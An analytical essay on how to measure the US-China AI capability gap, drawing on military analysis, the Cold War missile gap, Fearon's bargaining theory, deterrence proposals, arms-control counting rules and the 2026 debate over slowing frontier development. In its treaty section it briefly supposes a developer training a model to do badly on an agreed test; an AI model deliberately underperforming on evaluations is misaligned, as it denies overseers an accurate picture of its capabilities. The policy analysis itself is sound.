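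Biddle argues that how an army uses its forces matters more than how many it has. Since the First World War, successful armies have spread out, used cover, and coordinated their infantry, tanks and artillery. At Operation Goodwood in Normandy in July 1944, the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans but failed to break through a deep, well-prepared defence. Biddle also studied computer simulations of a 1991 tank battle between American and Iraqi forces. In the simulations, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis avoided errors such as preparing their positions badly, even though American equipment stayed the same.

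Target-recognition software should follow the same pattern. It will find most of the enemy's vehicles if they are parked in the open, but far fewer if the enemy hides them under trees, moves them at night and puts out decoys. The value of a better model therefore depends partly on how skilled the enemy is.

### One mission, worked through

A simple assessment might compare how well two armies, A and B, can use drones to destroy each other's supply trucks. The expected number of trucks destroyed each week is:

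trucks destroyed = S × t × j × d

S is the number of drone flights, t is the chance that the chosen target is a real truck, j is the chance that the drone gets through jamming, and d is the chance that it then destroys the truck. In this invented example, army A has better recognition software. Army B has more drones and updates its software within a week, while A needs six weeks. The later columns show the situation soon after both armies introduce new jamming and decoys, when B has updated its software and A hasn't.

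| | A at first | B at first | A later | B later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights per week (S) | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Target is real (t) | 90% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Gets through jamming (j) | 60% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Destroys the truck (d) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Trucks destroyed per week | 270 | 263 | 50 | 180 |

The armies start out almost level, because B's extra drones make up for its worse software. After the countermeasures, B destroys more than three times as many trucks as A. Solving the jamming problem alone would not restore A's position. If j returned to 60% while the decoys still worked, A would destroy 150 trucks a week, so A would also have to teach its software to recognise the decoys.

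Destroying trucks is still only a step towards a military aim. Suppose each army has 600 trucks, needs 400 to keep its troops supplied and receives 100 replacements a week. Losing 50 a week would do no lasting harm. Losing 180 a week would leave an army short in the third week, and losing 270 a week in the second. An assessment therefore also needs to include how many trucks each side has, how fast it replaces them and how much transport its plan requires.

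Each quantity needs its own evidence. Factory output, stocks and the number of trained pilots set a limit on S. Trials with realistic decoys and camouflage can give t, and flights against copies of the enemy's jammers can give j. Warhead tests give d. Update time is easy to overlook because it depends on how quickly video gets back from the front, how many engineers there are and who has to approve new software.

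An army can measure these things for itself but usually has to guess them for its rival. It can still work out which guesses matter. In the later stage of the example, B destroys more trucks than A as long as more than about 11% of its drones get through. An analyst who can't tell whether the true figure is 20% or 40% can still conclude that B is ahead on this mission, but the two figures lead to very different estimates of how soon A will run out of trucks.

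## What happens when the gap is hidden or misjudged?

Most comparisons of American and Chinese AI use models that outsiders can test. If nobody outside a company has seen its best model, even a careful measurement of public models can give a wrong estimate of the gap. Governments have made expensive mistakes of this kind before, and several proposals for controlling AI depend on an accurate estimate.

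### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic staff had Mythos Preview in February 2026, weeks before the company announced it in April. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, estimates how much this changes the gap. In April, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. Judging by public models, China seemed to be less than two months behind. The comment puts the gap at about six months when Mythos Preview is counted from February. That figure is a rough guess, but counting the unreleased model does widen the gap.

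A Chinese company may also wait before releasing a model, so the correction has two parts:

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a Chinese model comes out three months after an equally good American one. If the American company held its finished model for two months before releasing it and the Chinese company held its own for two weeks, the true lag is four and a half months. Outsiders know the release dates but seldom know how long each company held its model.

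The delays may be growing. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release the strongest. If companies hold back models for safety reasons, their public models will stop improving and Chinese developers will seem to catch up, even if the real gap is growing. Without published scores for the internal models, nobody outside the companies can say how many months those models add to the lead.

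### Skills that a developer removes or a test misses

A low score can also reflect a developer's choice. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in October that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, so it failed twice as often. The higher score is the better guide to what Moonshot can build, although users who download the model get the version that scored 81%. Because the weights are public, someone with suitable training material could try to restore the missing skill.

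American companies often leave such skills in the model and block dangerous requests instead. The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 switched off these protections on the American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block the hacking tasks. The tests therefore compared the most each model could do. But a criminal with an ordinary account would choose between a weaker Chinese model that helps and a stronger American one that usually refuses.

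The scoring method can also hide or exaggerate a gap. On a test of developing attacks on known software flaws, the leading American models earned a little over twice as many points as Kimi K3 when partial progress counted. But they gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

The number of attempts is another setting. Kimi K3 completed the institutes' 32-step simulated attack on a company network once in ten tries, while the strongest public American model succeeded six or seven times. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an evaluator who made only three attempts would have had a 73% chance of seeing no success, and might have concluded that the model couldn't complete the attack. An attacker who made 22 attempts would have a 90% chance of at least one success.

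Token limits have a similar effect. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, so a run that needed 110 million would have counted as a failure. Prompts also matter. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell without the developer's own prompt. Evaluators usually know less than a foreign model's developer about how to get the best from it, so errors like these will tend to make a rival look weaker than it is.

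### Learning from the leader's answers

Even an accurate score doesn't show how a developer reached it. The developer may have distilled a leader's model, which means sending it many requests, keeping the good answers and training another model to produce similar ones. Good answers often show the reasoning as well as the result, so the follower can skip some of the leader's expensive trial and error. The follower's score then depends partly on access to the leader's models.

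On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

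For measurement, the important dispute is over how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying Washington saw it as the main reason they had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. According to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026), Anthropic has also blamed unauthorised distillation, but it competes with the companies it accuses.

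Kimi K3 was close to American models on general tests but far behind on hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so copied answers would contain few examples of hacking, which would explain the difference. But Moonshot may simply have worked less on hacking. Its next model scored 90.5% on the hacking test before Moonshot removed the cyberattack material, compared with 33% for Kimi K3. Unless Moonshot found a way around the filters, it learned the skill in about three months without much help from American models' answers.

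More direct evidence comes from Z.ai, which had planned to release a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company missed the date partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The claim comes from one anonymous source, but if it is true, Z.ai relied on American models enough that losing access to them delayed the release.

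Chinese developers have other ways to keep up. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 that same month and says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times its size. Such efficiency matters because Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in a year as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Chinese developers currently lag by about three months on a broad index, but they have both efficient methods and some access to American models. The index doesn't show how far behind they would be without that access.

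### The missile gap

A well-known mistake about a rival's technology began in 1957. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. Many Americans came to believe that there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. A year later, American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity to build hundreds of ICBMs within a few years.

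| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 possible in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number in 1961, according to later accounts | About 4 |

The 1958 estimate went wrong mainly because it described what Soviet factories could build. The first Soviet ICBM was enormous, took hours to prepare and needed a large launch site, so Soviet leaders built only a few and waited for a better design. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages.

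American spy planes found few missile sites, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so people who believed in a missile gap could argue that the missiles were somewhere else. In June 1961 the US Air Force, which stood to gain most from a larger missile programme, thought the joint estimate was too low, while the Army and Navy thought the Soviet Union had only a few ICBMs. Satellite photographs soon showed that the lower figures were closer to the truth.

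By then John F. Kennedy had made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 campaign, and his administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official corrected the mistake by announcing that the United States was far ahead, and some historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba the next year.

An analyst who estimates a rival's AI from its chips risks the same error, because chips show what a country could train rather than what it has trained. The estimate could be too high if the country uses its chips badly, a possibility the 1958 estimate didn't allow for with Soviet factories. It could be too low if the country has a method that gets far more out of its chips. Satellites settled the missile question, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what model is inside.

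### How a wrong estimate can start a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight. War harms both sides, so both should prefer a settlement that reflects the likely outcome.

Suppose countries A and B both want something worth 1, and A would win a war for it with probability p. War would cost A an amount a and B an amount b, on the same scale. On average A would get p − a from fighting, and B would get 1 − p − b. Both sides therefore do at least as well as in a war if they agree to give A a share x in this range:

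p − a ≤ x ≤ p + b

If A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the disputed prize by fighting, any settlement that gives A between 50% and 70% of the prize leaves both sides at least as well off as war would.

But suppose B doesn't know about A's new weapon and thinks A has only a 30% chance of winning. B will offer at most 0.4, and A will refuse anything below 0.5, so no settlement is acceptable to both. In general, an acceptable settlement exists only if A's estimate of its own chance is at most a + b higher than B's, so the less damaging a war looks, the smaller the disagreement needed to cause it.

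A could try to solve the problem by telling B how strong it is. But weak states have a reason to claim strength, as Khrushchev did, so B may not believe it. Proving the claim could also destroy the advantage. If A's AI had found flaws in B's air-defence software, A could prove this only by revealing something that helped B find and repair them. Fearon argues that private information is dangerous when states have reasons to hide it or lie about it, and with AI they have both.

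Accurate information would not remove every danger. Fearon also described a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. Suppose a country has a 50% chance of winning a war today but will have only a 20% chance next year, because its rival's AI is improving faster. If the disputed prize is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1, fighting now is worth 0.4 to the declining country. Whatever the rival promises today, it will concede at most 0.3 next year.

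A perfect measurement of a fast-growing gap could therefore make an attack more likely. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* makes the related argument that a state that believes it is losing might resort to extreme measures, so its rival's confidence in victory could be dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps instead sees a long period of uncertainty about rivals' abilities as the main danger, and thinks a faster, more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Openness would help with the first of Fearon's problems, but speed would probably make the second worse.

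### Deterring a project nobody can see

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which aims to make a dash for AI dominance too risky to attempt. As Fujimoto and Benz explain, the idea resembles nuclear deterrence. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state threatens to respond to a rival's progress, which is harder to detect than the attack that would trigger a nuclear response. The state therefore has to know when the rival's project is getting close, and the rival must believe that the state will find out.

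Mistakes could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 5% of suspicious AI projects are real bids for dominance, and a spy agency recognises 80% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. Of every 1,000 suspicious projects, it would flag 40 real bids and 95 harmless projects, and miss 10 real bids. If its government sabotaged every flagged project, about 70% of the attacks would hit harmless ones.

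*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a lagging country would have to act before its rival had trained sufficiently capable AI. But early in a project, there is less evidence of what it will produce. If a government waited for clear proof, sabotage might no longer work.

Countries also have good reasons to hide their projects. In Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on AI development: making them unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the potential attacker. Hiding a data centre makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it also makes reassurance harder and leaves rivals to guess what is inside. Threats of retaliation are weaker against secret sabotage, because a country may not be able to tell who carried it out.

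How much a lagging country should fear a rival's AI lead depends on what that lead could do. Pimpale thinks it could undermine nuclear deterrence by making missile defences and submarine-tracking systems cheap. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so a country can overwhelm its rival's defences cheaply. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. But that would be a hundredfold fall, and Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

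Fearon, in an essay in the same collection as Mueller's, doubts that AI would allow a successful surprise attack on a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect important systems from networks. Fearon has the better argument for now, because an attacker would need almost every part of the plan to work the first time. But a government could act on a mistaken fear. Pimpale expects worried countries to build more nuclear weapons and rely more on launching them at the first warning, even before anyone has the feared technology.

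### What a treaty could count

Arms-control treaties avoid the question of who is stronger overall by limiting objects that both sides can count. The 1972 agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of missile launchers, allowing the Soviet Union about 1,600 for land-based ICBMs and the United States 1,054. It left out bombers, accuracy and the number of warheads on each missile, which were American strengths. Satellite images showed silos but not how many warheads a missile carried, and both countries went on adding warheads.

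Later treaties did limit warheads, but their counting rules were still approximate. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 could carry about 20 nuclear cruise missiles, and it left out short-range nuclear weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026. Both sides could accept such rules because each could check the other, and because the uncounted weapons weren't enough to stop either side from retaliating.

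Even physical weapons could be hard to check. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Their warheads differed, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz say AI has no equivalent test that experts on both sides would accept as proof of what a system can do.

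Benchmark scores would make poor treaty limits. A developer could train a model to do badly on the agreed test, or keep a stronger one private. Chips are easier to count, but if the compute needed for a given result keeps halving about every eight months, a country whose methods were a year ahead would get 2.8 times as much out of the same hardware. A fixed limit on training compute would also weaken over time, because every eight months developers could use the same compute to get results that had previously taken twice as much.

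The two sides also want different things from a deal. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use the threat of throttling China to encourage a mutual deal. Pimpale doubts that a leading country would join a treaty that helped only its rival, because arms control has worked only when both sides bore similar burdens. A treaty that froze AI at current levels would preserve the American lead, while one based on parity would give it up. If neither side knows the size of that lead, they can't agree on what they would be giving up.

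Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, suggest a way around part of this problem. They argue that military and civilian AI are too alike for inspectors to check one without exposing secrets about the other. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as special hardware or digital watermarks, that make military systems recognisable. Companies might comply to keep access to valuable markets. The standards would make declared military systems easier to inspect, but a civilian model that could also plan an attack would still be hard to classify.

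### Would slowing down lose the lead?

These uncertainties became important to American policy in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called on companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators get employee-like access to AI companies, that democracies coordinate limits on the speed of progress, and that they seek an agreement with countries such as China. He said the plan would not sacrifice America's lead.

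Opponents of a slowdown replied that the lead was too valuable to risk. President Trump played down the need for checks on AI and said he worried about losing America's edge over China (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). US House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would give up that edge (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, had already estimated the lead at only six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through too much regulation (Moriarty, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026).

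If China's speed doesn't depend on America's, a slowdown that delays the United States by three months would erase a three-month lead. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successors. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A three-month lead would survive the first delay but not the second. The estimates are very uncertain, and a lead that included unreleased models might be longer.

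tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, object to treating China's speed as fixed. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. In their view, the important question is "What would the US-China gap look like if we slowed down?"

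A simple model shows why the answer can't be read off the current gap. Suppose a follower gains h points a year on some index through its own work, plus k points a year for every point by which it trails, because it learns from the leader's better models. The gap settles where both improve at the same speed:

gap = (leader's yearly progress − h) / k

The table compares two invented followers that now trail by the same amount.

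| | Follower A | Follower B |
|---|---|---|
| Progress from its own work (h) | 8 points a year | 2 points a year |
| Yearly gain for each point behind (k) | 1 point | 2 points |
| Gap if the leader gains 14 points a year | 6 points | 6 points |
| Gap if the leader slows to 10 points a year | 2 points | 4 points |
| Gap if the leader slows to 7 points a year | None: A overtakes | 2.5 points |

If the leader slows to 10 points a year, follower A's lag eventually falls from about five months to two and a half, but follower B's hardly changes. The two followers look the same on any leaderboard until the leader slows down. Opponents of a slowdown are right to worry if China is more like A, but if it is more like B, the United States could slow down considerably and stay ahead.

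Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the argument relies too much on a lead of a few months, which China could erase by distilling American models or stealing their weights. He considers computing power the real American advantage and estimates it at nine to one, somewhat higher than Epoch AI's seven to one. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have (9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI.

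Research speed rises more slowly than compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The American company could then work at just over half speed and still keep pace with the Chinese one. He also thinks a steadier pace might lose little time, because OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. His argument is stronger than one based on how many months ahead the United States is, but it holds only if the United States keeps its advantage in chips and China doesn't find a much more efficient way to use its own.

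Supporters of a slowdown also disagree about what to do with a short lead. Amodei rejects a general pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls while seeking cooperation with China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the reasoning behind this position, which is that the United States can accept a slowdown only if it slows China at the same time. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, so the United States should pause and try hard to negotiate an international deal. Chinese experts whom Qi quotes see little difference between the American camps because they think both want to contain China.

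The gap may widen whatever Washington decides about its own companies. Ahmed (2026) wrote on 27 November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Because the lag grows by a day every day between releases, a developer three months behind on release day would be nine months behind after six months and 15 months after a year. The national gap would grow less if other Chinese companies released better models in between.

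The crackdown could also help settle the argument about slowing down. If Chinese progress slows sharply in 2027 as American models become harder to access, that would suggest that much of the progress was derived from those models. But the new American limits on renting chips abroad took effect in the same month that Z.ai missed its release date, so it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown comes from losing the models' answers rather than American chips.
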